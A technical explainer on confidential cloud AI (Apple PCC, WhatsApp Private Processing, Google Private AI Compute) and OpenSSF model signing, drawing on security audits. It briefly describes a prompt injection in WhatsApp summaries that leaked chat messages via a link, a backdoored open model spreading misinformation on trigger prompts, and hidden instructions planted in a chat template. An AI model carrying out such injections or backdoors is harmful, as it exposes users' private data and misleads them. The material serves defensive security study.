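Cryptography can't guarantee the deletion in step 6 in the same way, because a server that has read a prompt could keep a copy if its software were written to do so. Apple therefore removed the usual ways for data to get out. The servers have no remote shell, debugging mode or general-purpose logging, and only predefined metrics can leave the machine. They run only code that Apple has signed. At every restart, the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips, creates new encryption keys for the server's storage.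 It never saves the old keys, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

Dittmar and colleagues tested PCC with thousands of benchmark questions and found that its answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with PCC deleting prompts, but a server could store prompts without using them in later answers. Researchers have to examine the software to find evidence of deletion.

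### The check runs on the phone

The phone checks each server and refuses to use any that fails. Apple therefore can't restore service during an outage by letting unapproved servers skip the check, as an operator could if the check ran on its own servers. To use those servers, Apple would have to change the software on people's phones or add the new server software to the public log.

Apple also wrote the phone's software, so an independent test of how the phone checks servers is useful. Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered iOS 26.2 and macOS 15.5 and confirmed that both use the PCC protocol and that a background program validates servers' attestations before it sends anything. When they changed the stored expiry date on some old tokens, the request failed and the device showed a message that the service was unavailable.

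The check protects people well against a rogue administrator or a hacked server, but less well against Apple itself, which could in theory release a phone update that weakens the check. Researchers can reverse-engineer an iPhone's software and might notice such an update, but the phone couldn't stop it.

### Making it hard to target one person

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access may eventually break into a server. Non-targetability limits what that attacker gains. The load balancer can't identify who sent a request, so it can't steer a particular politician's prompts to the compromised machine. Each phone also encrypts its prompt for only a few servers.

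Suppose a fleet has 10,000 servers, an attacker controls ten of them, and each phone encrypts its prompt for 20 servers chosen at random. The figures are invented, since Apple's announcement doesn't give real ones. The chance that the attacker could decrypt a given prompt is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{10}{10{,}000}\right)^{20} \approx 2\%$$

Over 100 requests from the same person, though, the attacker's chance of being able to decrypt at least one rises to about 86%. Random selection therefore protects a single sensitive prompt fairly well but protects a frequent user much less. That user also relies on the attacker not knowing who wrote the prompts. Trail of Bits pointed out that Apple can strip identifying details only from the metadata, and an email that someone asks PCC to summarise usually contains names.

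The relay's separation fails if its operator and Apple share address records. IronCore Labs, a security vendor, notes that even when the separation holds, Apple could single out a region, though not a user. Apple says outsiders can statistically audit the load balancer's choices to check whether it favours compromised servers. Trail of Bits doubted this, because an attacker with that much control could probably fake the statistics unless the auditors measured traffic on the network itself.

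Dittmar and colleagues found a smaller gap in the tokens. Each single-use token contains a value computed from the phone's long-lived token and a random salt:

$$\text{nonce} = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{long-lived token} \,\|\, \text{salt})$$

Anyone who holds both tokens and the salt can tell that several requests came from the same device, but not whose device it is. Apple reduces the risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request, though a compromised server would have them.

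Several of Apple's checks on tokens were also looser than documented. The researchers could use a "one-time" token two to five times, and tokens from a different Mac worked. Servers accepted long-lived tokens with the signature overwritten by zeros, although the published source code checks that signature. These gaps mostly weaken Apple's control over who uses PCC, which matters less to users than a leak would. But the missing signature check shows that a researcher can read the right source code and still be wrong about what the live service does.

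### What researchers can inspect

In October 2024, Apple published *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* and let anyone with a suitable Mac study the system. The main tool is the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software in a virtual machine with small changes to the kernel and the start-up process. Researchers can download the program files for each release, check that the log is consistent, send prompts to demonstration models and modify the software to see how it responds.

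Apple also published source code for some of the components that matter most to privacy, including the code that creates and validates attestations, the program on the phone that enforces the log check, and the filter that controls which log messages may leave a server.

In 2024, Apple offered bounties of up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with full privileges. It offered up to $250,000 for accessing users' request data outside the protected servers, $100,000 for running code that attestation doesn't cover, and $50,000 for finding a leak caused by a configuration error.

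Researchers in the programme have found at least one serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used the virtual environment to find a flaw in the software that prepares PCC servers at start-up, and that Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. A phone's check can't detect this kind of flaw, because Apple approved and logged the vulnerable software.

The software is harder to inspect than it could be. Apple has published only part of the source code, and researchers can't compile it to reproduce the files that run on the servers, as Dittmar and colleagues note. The files also lack labels that would make them easier to understand. A researcher can confirm that a downloaded file matches the logged hash, but has to reverse-engineer the file to find out what it does.

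### Ninety days before anyone can look

A phone accepts server software as soon as its measurement is in the log, but Apple has up to 90 days after that to publish the software itself. It promises to publish earlier if the relevant software updates come out first. Until Apple publishes the software, outsiders can inspect only its hash, while phones may already be sending prompts to servers running it.

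If Apple, or someone who had taken over its release process, logged a version that secretly copied prompts, phones would accept it. Apple would then have to publish the malicious files, because no others would match the logged hash, or publicly miss the deadline for releasing them. This makes secret surveillance risky for Apple, but prompts could leak for three months before the files were due, plus the time a researcher needed to find the malicious code.

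The 90-day limit is much weaker than the usual one-day limit for web certificates, whose contents are readable as soon as they appear in a log. Apple calls its promise to publish every version an enforceable guarantee because phones refuse software that isn't in the log. That check enforces only the listing, and Apple doesn't describe phones rejecting a version whose files are overdue.

Apple could fix much of this by publishing the files before phones accept them, but outsiders would then see urgent security patches before the servers were protected. A shorter time limit for publishing routine releases would avoid that problem.

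### Apple holds the attestation keys

Trail of Bits praised the design as far better than most cloud AI services, but objected that attestation gives users limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys." Apple makes the chips and runs the certificate authority that certifies servers as genuine.

If Apple certified a key held outside a genuine server, whoever had the key could forge reports, just as if they had stolen a key from a chip. Researchers could not detect the forgery by inspecting the log and every published file.

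Apple's main defence is its process for certifying servers. It takes high-resolution images of the components at the factory, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again in the data centre while an outside observer monitors. It then issues certificates in formal ceremonies. Each ceremony requires people from three separate Apple teams, and every server must pass five checks, according to EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026). The controls also include a search for certificates that the offline signing machines may have issued outside a ceremony, which is close to the abuse Trail of Bits describes in its objection.

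A SOC 3 report is the public counterpart of the SOC 2 reports that companies like OpenAI share with customers. In Apple's report, the accountancy firm EY concluded that Apple's controls over server provisioning were effective from May 2025 to April 2026, but gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services. EY also did not test the work of Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which provide physical security at some of the sites PCC uses.

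A phone checks the particular servers it is about to use, while EY reviewed a past year and gave a general opinion, which Apple has updated each quarter. But EY could examine how people handled servers and signing keys, which a phone cannot check. The phone's check is only as good as the certificates it accepts, so users of Apple's own servers depend on the ceremonies as well as the cryptography.

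However, EY's report is for Apple's management, members of its research device programme and its enterprise customers. Anyone else, including most users, may read it but "may not rely on" it, and has to agree not to hold EY responsible.

### The move to Google Cloud

On June 8, 2026 Apple announced that it would run part of PCC in Google's data centres. Apple had built its next generation of models with technology from Google's Gemini family and needed Nvidia GPUs for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the five requirements remain the same. The hardware is different, with Intel processors that run protected virtual machines, Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip, which checks the machine as it starts.

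Google now hosts the servers and has physical access to them, so Apple added protections against Google. One is an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. The ledger should make it harder to secretly add an extra machine or swap a part for a tampered one, although Apple didn't specify in its announcement who else can read it.

The other addition applies to components that could leak user data if compromised. Their attestation must trace back to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. If an attacker stole Intel's signing key, for example, they could forge an Intel report but would still have to defeat another vendor's hardware to get such a component accepted.

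Apple also treats the software underneath the protected virtual machine as something outsiders need to inspect. Confidential computing is meant to make that software irrelevant to security, but researchers keep finding ways to extract secrets. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog, describes a record of vulnerabilities that grows every year, though it credits PCC with taking the model further. Apple's transparency promise covers everything from firmware to the application. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the underlying software so that outsiders can inspect it.

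#### How much of the objection remains

The new design answers part of Trail of Bits' objection. On Google's servers, Apple is no longer the only company vouching for the hardware, and no single vendor can vouch for the most sensitive components by itself. This improves on a system in which one company makes the chip, certifies it and runs it.

The change doesn't extend to Apple's own servers. Apple describes the ledger as covering Google Cloud hardware and presents the two roots of trust as part of the Google version. *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's. Apple's servers still rely on certificates from Apple's authority. Their hardware therefore has less outside verification than the hardware Apple rents from Google.

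Apple also keeps full control of the software in both places, and its devices trust only versions it has approved. This stops Google from installing its own version, but Apple alone still decides which software is acceptable. The log, with its 90-day gap, is still the protection against a bad decision by Apple.

Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, argues that Apple needed Google's computing capacity and designed the privacy measures around that need. He also asks what happens if a government orders Google to hand over data. If the protections work, Google holds only encrypted data and can't produce readable prompts. A government could instead order a company to tamper with the machines, but this would be harder to do secretly because separate vendors are involved. A U.S. court could in theory order Google, Intel and Nvidia to cooperate, since all three are American companies.

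It is also unclear how quickly Apple introduced the protections. Apple wrote in June that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, but it didn't list which protections would be missing at first.

### What Apple has published since June

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a scale from 0 to 3 for cloud AI at the Confidential Computing Summit later in June, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 relies on policies. Level 1 adds an isolated, measured system that auditors can examine, and Level 2 adds public verification, anonymous access and non-targetability. Level 3 systems must also resist hardware tampering and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium,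 an industry group, Krstić argued that most systems in use reach Level 1 at best. Apple wrote the scale, and its top level closely matches the protections Apple advertises for PCC.

The most useful source for researchers is Apple's PCC Security Guide, which explains how each part works. Apple promised in June to add the Google version later in the year. *Change record* (2026), from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, dates a large revision of the guide's contents page to July 7 and a further update to August 14. The July contents page that ConductAtlas captured includes many new topics, but no entry mentions Google Cloud. Apple posted nothing new about PCC on its security research site between the June announcement and October 9, so it had not announced there that the Google servers had all their protections.

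Two of the new topics affect the original promises. One is "transitive trust", in which a PCC server checks the attestations of other PCC servers on the phone's behalf. A complicated request may need several servers, and checking each one from the phone would be slow. But with transitive trust, the phone verifies only some of the servers itself and relies on their software to reject bad ones further along the chain.

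The other is an agent that handles conversations over a lasting connection, with what the guide calls "bounded cross-request state." In 2024 Apple promised that no user data would remain in any form after the response. A conversation requires some memory, so keeping earlier messages briefly isn't necessarily a breach, but "stateless" now needs a more precise definition. The important details for users are how long the data lasts and whether the server erases it when the connection ends.

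The guide also describes settings that Apple can change while a server is running. These settings could explain why Dittmar and colleagues found a signature check in the source code that the live servers didn't seem to apply, though the team didn't establish the cause. To understand how a server behaves, researchers need to know its settings as well as its code, and the guide now lists the programs that use such settings.

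### The cost of confidential GPUs

Encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPU takes time. NVIDIA measured the effect on its HGX B300 servers running Qwen 3.5, a large open-weight model. Confidential mode reduced the tokens (word fragments) each GPU produced per second by 1.0% to 7.5%. At a 7.5% reduction, an operator would need about 8% more GPUs to do the same work.

The largest loss came with 128 simultaneous requests and prompts of 1,024 tokens. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the loss never exceeded 3.6%. NVIDIA explains that each piece of work sent to the GPU adds security overhead, so the total overhead is higher for many small pieces than for a few large ones.

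These figures come from NVIDIA's own test, which used specially adapted software. NVIDIA also recorded how long users waited for the first token but left that out of its table of results. The test wasn't run on Apple's system and doesn't cover the relay, the phone's checks or the staff who certify servers. Still, the results suggest that, for large models on recent hardware, GPU encryption is a modest part of the overhead of a service like PCC.

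## WhatsApp Private Processing and Google Private AI Compute: what outside auditors found

Meta's Private Processing does for WhatsApp roughly what Private Cloud Compute does for the iPhone. It runs AI models in TEEs on Meta's machines, where the models can summarise a group chat or help someone word a reply without revealing the messages to Meta. The feature is optional and receives messages only when a user makes a request.

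Apple designs its own server chips and keeps its own log of approved server software, while Meta depends on other companies for both. AMD processors encrypt the servers' memory and sign attestations, and Nvidia GPUs run the models in confidential mode. Fastly, a content delivery company, operates the relay that hides users' internet addresses from Meta. Cloudflare keeps Meta's log and also audits WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys.

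In April 2025, Meta described the path a request takes. The phone obtains an anonymous credential and connects through Fastly's relay to a gateway at Meta. The gateway forwards the connection to a protected server called the orchestrator. Before the phone sends any messages, it checks AMD's signature on the orchestrator's attestation and Cloudflare's signature on the measurement. If either check fails, the phone closes the connection.

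The orchestrator similarly checks the servers behind it. One runs the model that writes the summary, and another runs a model that checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards. The phone verifies only the orchestrator, an arrangement like Apple's "transitive trust".

### Two audits before launch

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing in the first half of 2025. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that their findings came out that August, alongside WhatsApp's new writing assistant. One of the firms, Trail of Bits, had also reviewed Apple's design. For the Private Processing review, it had the source code, internal documents and access to deployed servers.

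*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 engineer-weeks of work by six consultants. The consultants assumed that attackers might be Meta's own staff, with physical access to the servers. They found no sign that Meta could see messages during processing or kept them afterwards, and confirmed that the app refuses to connect to servers that show evidence of tampering.

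They also found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four. It left the other eight unfixed, all low-severity or informational, and gave its reasons for each. One was that a future quantum computer might decrypt traffic recorded today. Another was that an insider might combine usage statistics with the timing of requests to narrow down who sent them.

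NCC Group, the second firm, spent 115 person-days on the system. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) lists 21 findings, none rated above medium. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and planned work on the last.

The firms' ratings aren't directly comparable. For example, both found that the app did not properly check whether a processor had AMD's latest security fixes. Trail of Bits rated this high severity, while NCC Group rated it low risk because its score also reflects how hard a flaw is to exploit.

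### Valid attestations from unsafe servers

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* covers four of the high-severity findings. Each would have let an attacker read users' messages while the users' phones received an attestation that passed every check.

After the hardware measured the server's software, the server loaded a file of settings from the host machine, which Meta's administrators control. Some settings can change which code a program runs, so malicious settings could have changed what the server ran without changing the measurement.

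The settings describe Meta's internal network and may change too quickly to be measured, as Bakos Lang and colleagues explain. Instead, the server now treats them as potentially hostile. It accepts only settings on a fixed list, limits each value to 50 harmless characters, and finishes these checks before any other start-up program uses the values. NCC Group had also noticed unmeasured settings, but it was mainly concerned about changes to network addresses and rated the problem low risk.

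When a virtual machine starts, the hypervisor gives it tables that describe its hardware. Meta's measurement covered the operating system but not these tables. The hypervisor is outside the protected area, so it could have supplied false tables that led the operating system to expose private memory. The attestation would still have correctly identified the running software. Meta now uses a start-up program, adapted from Google's open-source Oak project, that checks the tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement.

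**The app accepted the firmware version reported by the machine without checking it independently.** AMD regularly fixes security flaws in its processors' firmware, and each attestation includes the machine's firmware version. Compromised old firmware could therefore report an up-to-date version in an attestation with a valid signature.

AMD's certificates offer a more reliable source. Each processor derives its signing key from a secret $s$ inside the chip and the version $v$ of its firmware. In outline,

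$$k_v = \mathrm{KDF}(s, v)$$

where KDF is a one-way function that turns a secret into a key. Firmware can derive the keys for older versions but not for newer ones. AMD's certificate for each key states the version it belongs to, so old firmware can write a higher number in its report but can't sign the report with the matching key. The app now compares the two numbers and rejects any version below a minimum that Meta sets in the app's code.

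**The phone could not check that an attestation report was fresh.** The report contained the server's public key but no random value from the phone, so the server could reuse one report for any number of connections. Someone who broke into a protected server once and copied its private key could have impersonated it from then on, without further access to the machine. The report they presented would have been authentic but out of date. Each report now includes a random value from the phone's connection, and the server creates a new key for each request.

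Trail of Bits regards these as mistakes in Meta's implementation rather than basic flaws in TEEs, though it expects other services to repeat them. It thinks testing with faulty components and malicious inputs would have caught many of the problems. A customer can't spot such mistakes by checking an attestation, because the attestation doesn't show which inputs the designers forgot to measure.

Another high-severity finding was that the servers didn't verify Nvidia's attestation of the GPUs. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated on October 20, 2026, each server with a GPU now compares the GPU's report with Nvidia's reference values at startup and shuts down if they don't match.

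### Old approvals and recognisable users

NCC Group also found that phones accepted Cloudflare's signature on a version of the server software no matter how old the signature was. If someone discovered a flaw in that version, Meta could install a new one, but an attacker could keep running the old one and phones would still trust it.

Meta responded by making approvals expire after 90 days. The orchestrator also has to enforce this limit on the servers behind it, but its host could lie to it about the date. It therefore used the later of its own time and the time in the phone's request:

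$$\max(t_{\text{phone}},\, t_{\text{server}}) - t_{\text{signed}} \le 90\ \text{days}$$

A host that turned the server's clock back gained nothing, because the phone's time was then the later one.

According to Meta, the time limits are now more specific, with approvals lasting weeks for the base software and months for models. The company also publishes a list of revoked software every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list expires after 24 hours. An attacker who keeps presenting an old list can therefore hide a new revocation for about a day at most.

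Both firms also found that Meta could have undermined the relay. A phone encrypts each request with a public key that belongs to Meta's gateway, and Meta used to supply that key. Meta could have given one person a unique key and recognised their requests at the gateway, even though Fastly was hiding their address. Phones now get the key from Fastly in a signed file that soon expires.

NCC Group's other medium-risk finding was that the host could attach network connections to the protected machine, which might have let data out. Meta blocked these connections.

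One of the low-risk findings was an attack that would have worked even if every server had been running the approved software. A member of a group chat could write a message that caused the AI to include in its summary a link containing other people's messages. Anyone who clicked the link would have sent those messages to the attacker. WhatsApp no longer makes links in summaries clickable.

#### Whom users still have to trust

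Bakos Lang and colleagues write that users must trust Meta not to put anything malicious in the closed-source parts, to tightly control who can get software signed, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. Both companies have contracts with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent to collusion is the damage to their reputations if caught.

AMD also has a lot of power, because it keeps the secrets from which its processors derive their signing keys. But Meta doesn't control those keys, so Trail of Bits' objection to Apple, which certifies its own servers as genuine, applies less to Meta. To pass off an unprotected machine as a TEE, Meta would need AMD's help or a key from a compromised AMD processor.

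### Why outsiders couldn't rebuild the software

An outsider can match an attested hash to published source code only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because the tools insert dates or folder names, or pack the files in a different order each time.

Hess and colleagues rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem. Nobody could rebuild the full WhatsApp server image from public sources. Researchers who obtained the finished image could take it apart, as they can with Apple's, but couldn't confirm that it was built from the source code the auditors had read. Trail of Bits later wrote that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

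The audits don't solve this problem. NCC Group mainly read the code as it stood at the start of its review and warned that the version Meta launched might differ. Meta now releases new base software about once a week, so a report from August 2025 is weak evidence about the exact program that handles a message today.

Meta also limits access to the files. It promises its programs to "eligible researchers", usually as part of each release. If a program contains a security fix that Meta has agreed to keep confidential for a time, Meta typically provides it within 90 days. Hess and colleagues had asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay for every release. They suggested that when Meta couldn't publish the software promptly, it pay an independent reviewer to examine the changes and publish the result.

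Meta keeps the models and their standing instructions private. Cloudflare signs hashes of both, so Meta can't replace an approved model without a new signature, but outsiders can't tell what the replacement does differently. NCC Group suggested depositing copies with a third party so that an investigator could establish exactly what had been running if a dispute arose.

Cloudflare's log is also simpler than the logs that browsers rely on. Meta says in a footnote that it is "a simple log maintained by a third party" and doesn't use a Merkle tree. Cloudflare timestamps and numbers the entries and makes sure each is unique. The phone receives Cloudflare's signature but no proof that the entry is in the list that researchers see. If Cloudflare signed a measurement and left it out of the list, the phone wouldn't detect the omission. Bakos Lang and colleagues criticised Meta's documents for calling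 these signatures "inclusion proofs", a term that normally refers to the Merkle tree proofs used for web certificates.

### When an attacker can touch the server

Researchers showed in 2025 that physical access to a server can be enough to defeat the TEEs in current AMD and Intel processors. AMD doesn't claim full protection against advanced physical attacks, so an operator needs other defences.

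One is a list of permitted processors. AMD's signature shows that the software is running on a genuine AMD processor, but AMD sells millions of them every year, and at the time of the audits WhatsApp would accept any of them. Guards at Meta's data centres therefore gave no protection against someone who compromised a processor elsewhere. NCC Group noted that this attacker would also need a foothold in Meta's network, because phones encrypt their requests to Meta's gateway, but an attacker who works for Meta may already have one. AMD's certificates are valid for seven years, and it has no system for revoking the certificate of a single processor.

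Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised processors in an external log, and considers this sufficient because auditors can look for processors known to be compromised. Hess and colleagues counted the problem as only partly fixed. As short-term solutions, they had proposed that Meta certify its own machines or that the app reject any processor missing from an approved list. Such a check would stop a connection to the wrong machine, whereas a log may reveal the machine only later. Meta says a future design will include cryptographic proof of the host's identity, which it expects to solve the problem completely. Apple's ledger of the hardware it uses at Google has a similar purpose.

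A list of processors is useful only if nobody has tampered with the ones on it. Hess and colleagues therefore recommended keeping records of who had handled each processor and using server cases that would show if someone had tampered with them. In the longer term, they wanted outside parties to verify these measures. Users would then have to rely on those parties, as Apple's users rely on EY.

The third defence is non-targetability, which Meta, like Apple, bases on an outside relay and anonymous credentials. But Meta also considers region when choosing a server, and Hess and colleagues noted that this could let an attacker target users by location.

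NCC Group considered physical attacks improbable as long as the system verified that each processor belonged to Meta, since an attacker would need custom tools and expert knowledge as well as access. It assumed that attacks on the links between GPUs were improbable too, and noted that each model ran on a single GPU at the time. In its current white paper, Meta also covers models that need several GPUs, and acknowledges that its present Nvidia hardware doesn't encrypt the data passing between them. Meta relies partly on the speed of those links and on the lack of commercial equipment that could intercept them. It is evaluating newer hardware that encrypts them.

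### Google checks its own servers

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on sensitive data from people's devices, such as messages, audio and screen contents. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes servers with AMD TEEs that receive and route requests. The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, on a platform that Google says offers protection comparable to a typical TEE. Cloudflare and Fastly operate the relays and are the independent parties in both Google's and Meta's systems.

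With WhatsApp, the phone checks the orchestrator's attestation itself, whereas in Google's first release it relies on Google to have checked the server's software properly. Google's version has the phone check that the server can use a particular secret key, and Google's internal systems control which servers can use it. One of them, Borg Prime, checks the server's attestation and issues an authorisation. Another holds the key and uses it only on behalf of servers with that authorisation.

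NCC Group reviewed this system as well. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report 100 person-days of work by ten consultants:

- 21 days on the overall design;
- 20 days on attestation and encryption;
- 44 days on the relay, the software log, the server that phones connect to, and controls on data leaving the system;
- 15 days on preparing the public report.

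The review excluded the AMD-based platform that protects many of the servers, as well as the phone apps that use the service. The consultants also had to trust Google for some of the work. They lacked permission to test what happens when a program crashes, so Google shared its screen and crashed three programs to show that the system saved no copy of their memory. They only lightly reviewed the service's connections to more than 370 other internal services.

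The outside auditors of Google Private AI Compute concluded that its design strongly protects users from a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose users' data. They consider this unavoidable because whoever builds the chips can add a hidden way to copy the data.

That argument is convincing for the chips but less so for the report's example, in which Borg Prime authorises a modified server that sends copies of user data elsewhere. An iPhone would reject such a server unless Apple had added the server's software to a public log. A company can't remove every opportunity to cheat, but a public log would make this one much harder to use in secret.

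#### Eleven findings and Google's replies

Anderson and colleagues list 11 findings, of which three are medium risk, four low risk and four informational. In two of the medium-risk findings, attackers could interrupt the service by exhausting a program's memory. Google said it was working on both.

The other one could let Google guess who sent a request. A phone has to obtain credentials before it sends the request, and Google could compare the timing of the two steps. If only one person were using the service at the time, the match would be obvious. Google called the risk theoretical because the service has so many users that matching is difficult. The consultants agreed that heavy traffic helps, but they considered timing the most prominent remaining threat to users' privacy, partly because an attack would probably go undetected. They understood that Google was developing a further protection.

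The auditors also warned that error messages might contain private data. Google replied that its software already removes all variable text from log messages when handling user data, and that automated tests check for failures. Google acknowledged that a bug could still let private data through.

The public report on Google Private AI Compute lists all 11 findings as "Reported". Readers can learn much more about what changed from the WhatsApp report, because NCC Group retested Meta's fixes and gave the result for each one.

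#### A ledger that outsiders couldn't use

Google publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before they handle any requests. At the time of the review, an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to match a hash to a program and its source code, so only Google and the auditors it admitted could check whether someone had compromised a component.

Even for them, the instructions didn't explain how to check that a signing key was genuine, so an auditor following the instructions would have accepted signatures made with a malicious key. The consultants also couldn't tell whether the log covered all the settings files that affect security, a problem similar to the one Trail of Bits found at Meta.

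Google presented the outside audit as a first step and promised more for later releases, without giving dates. It said it would let experts inspect the attestation evidence from both phones and servers to confirm that it includes only programs that are both approved by Google for the service and open to third-party examination. It also promised further audits, wider access to its code and programs, and rewards for researchers who find flaws.

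## OpenSSF model signing: proving who published a set of weights

Many developers publish their model weights on hubs such as Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. People who download them need to know that the files came from the named publisher and that nobody has altered them since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) in 2025 as a standard way for publishers to prove both with a digital signature.

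Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* describes how researchers in 2023 altered a popular open model to spread misinformation only on particular prompts, then uploaded it to a public hub. The model looked legitimate there and passed normal tests. Attackers can also target the hub itself. Hugging Face suffered a breach in July 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir launch AI safety pact after rogue OpenAI cyberattack*. Mint doesn't report any altered models, but an intruder who controls a hub's storage could swap the files that everyone downloads.

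A list of hashes on the hub gives little protection, because whoever replaces a file can probably replace its hash too. A user who saved the hash earlier would notice the swap. But *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a saved hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since then, and they may have been the wrong bytes from the start.

### How a publisher signs a release

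OMS works with ordinary company certificates and keys, but the library's developers recommend Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describe the following process.

1. **Hash every file.** This includes the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads.
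2. **Write the manifest.** The manifest lists each file's path $p_i$ with the hash of its contents $f_i$: $M = \{(p_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (p_n, H(f_n))\}$.
3. **Get a certificate.** The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys, and the publisher logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or the company's own login service. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. It expires after about ten minutes.
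4. **Sign the manifest.** The computer signs $M$ with the private key and then discards the key.
5. **Record the signature.** Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to Rekor, its public append-only log, and returns a proof of inclusion.

The signing tool packs the manifest, signature, certificate and log proof into one small file, which the publisher uploads with the model. Signing does not change the model's own files.

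Sigstore discards the signing key after use, so it can't be stolen later. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that long-lived signing keys can leak and let attackers sign malicious files. With Sigstore, an attacker has to log in as the publisher instead, so the signature's security depends heavily on how secure that login is.

A signature on the manifest covers the combination of files. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but somebody could then combine genuine files from different releases, such as new weights with old settings, and every signature would still be valid.

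### Three files, one of them changed

Suppose a release contains the weights, a tokenizer and a chat template, a text file that defines how software formats a conversation before passing it to the model. Someone with access to the hub adds a hidden instruction to the template without changing the other two files.

To check the download, a user needs the signature file and the identity that should have signed it. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to expect the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com, as confirmed by IBM's own login service. The verification tool checks that the certificate comes from Sigstore and names this identity, and that the signature fits the manifest. The certificate expired long ago, so the tool also uses the log entry to confirm that the publisher signed during those ten minutes. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.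 With invented and shortened hashes, the comparison looks like this:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the download | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | a94b… | a94b… | Yes |
| chat_template.jinja | 3fd0… | e862… | No |

The whole release fails the check, even though the weights are intact. Red Hat got the same result when it signed a Granite model, deleted the model's settings file and ran the check again.

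If the attacker writes e862… into the manifest, the signature becomes invalid. If the attacker signs a new manifest, the signature is valid but comes from the wrong identity, so the user's tool rejects it. Deleting the signature file works against anyone who accepts unsigned models. A system that enforces signatures must therefore reject any model without one, as Kliukovkin (2026) argues in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*.

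*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that relies on unsigned templates and settings, so signing only the weights would not catch it. Signing the full release and checking it before use would prevent the attack, but the paper notes that this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as files to edit freely.

### Finding a release the publisher never made

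Verification can't detect an attacker who signs as the publisher. A rogue employee or someone with a stolen login could sign an altered model under the company's official identity, and users' tools would accept it.

The log makes this hard to hide. Users' tools check for a log entry, so the attacker has to leave a public record under the company's name. The company can search the log for signatures under its own identity that match none of its releases. As with the certificates for 1.1.1.1, this works only if the company checks the log, and it may still have to track down the files to find out what the attacker changed.

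Sigstore runs its public log centrally. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, doesn't consider this a major problem, because monitors and witnesses can check the operator.

The security company Chainguard found a flaw that let an attacker with one stolen login token bypass the ten-minute limit and forge valid signatures indefinitely. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on December 3, 2026, reports that Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on November 22, the day they learned of the flaw.

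Publishers who sign with their own long-lived keys don't get the log's protection automatically. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to check signatures against NVIDIA's public certificate, with no log lookup. Someone who stole the matching private key could sign a model without leaving a public trace.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA was the first large publisher to adopt the format, and has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF launched version 1.0 of the signing library on April 4, 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the formal specification on June 25.

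The models with a "Signed" badge in the catalogue include Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature shows only that NVIDIA published this copy. A user who wants evidence that the weights are Meta's has to trust NVIDIA or compare them with Meta's own release.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. The prototype signs each model automatically during upload, under the identity of the uploader's account. OpenSSF calls the work an experiment in one place and an integration in another, so it isn't clear whether ordinary uploads now get signatures. Automatic signing saves authors effort, but if someone tampers with the model between training and upload, or takes over the author's account, Kaggle will sign the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as possible after training.

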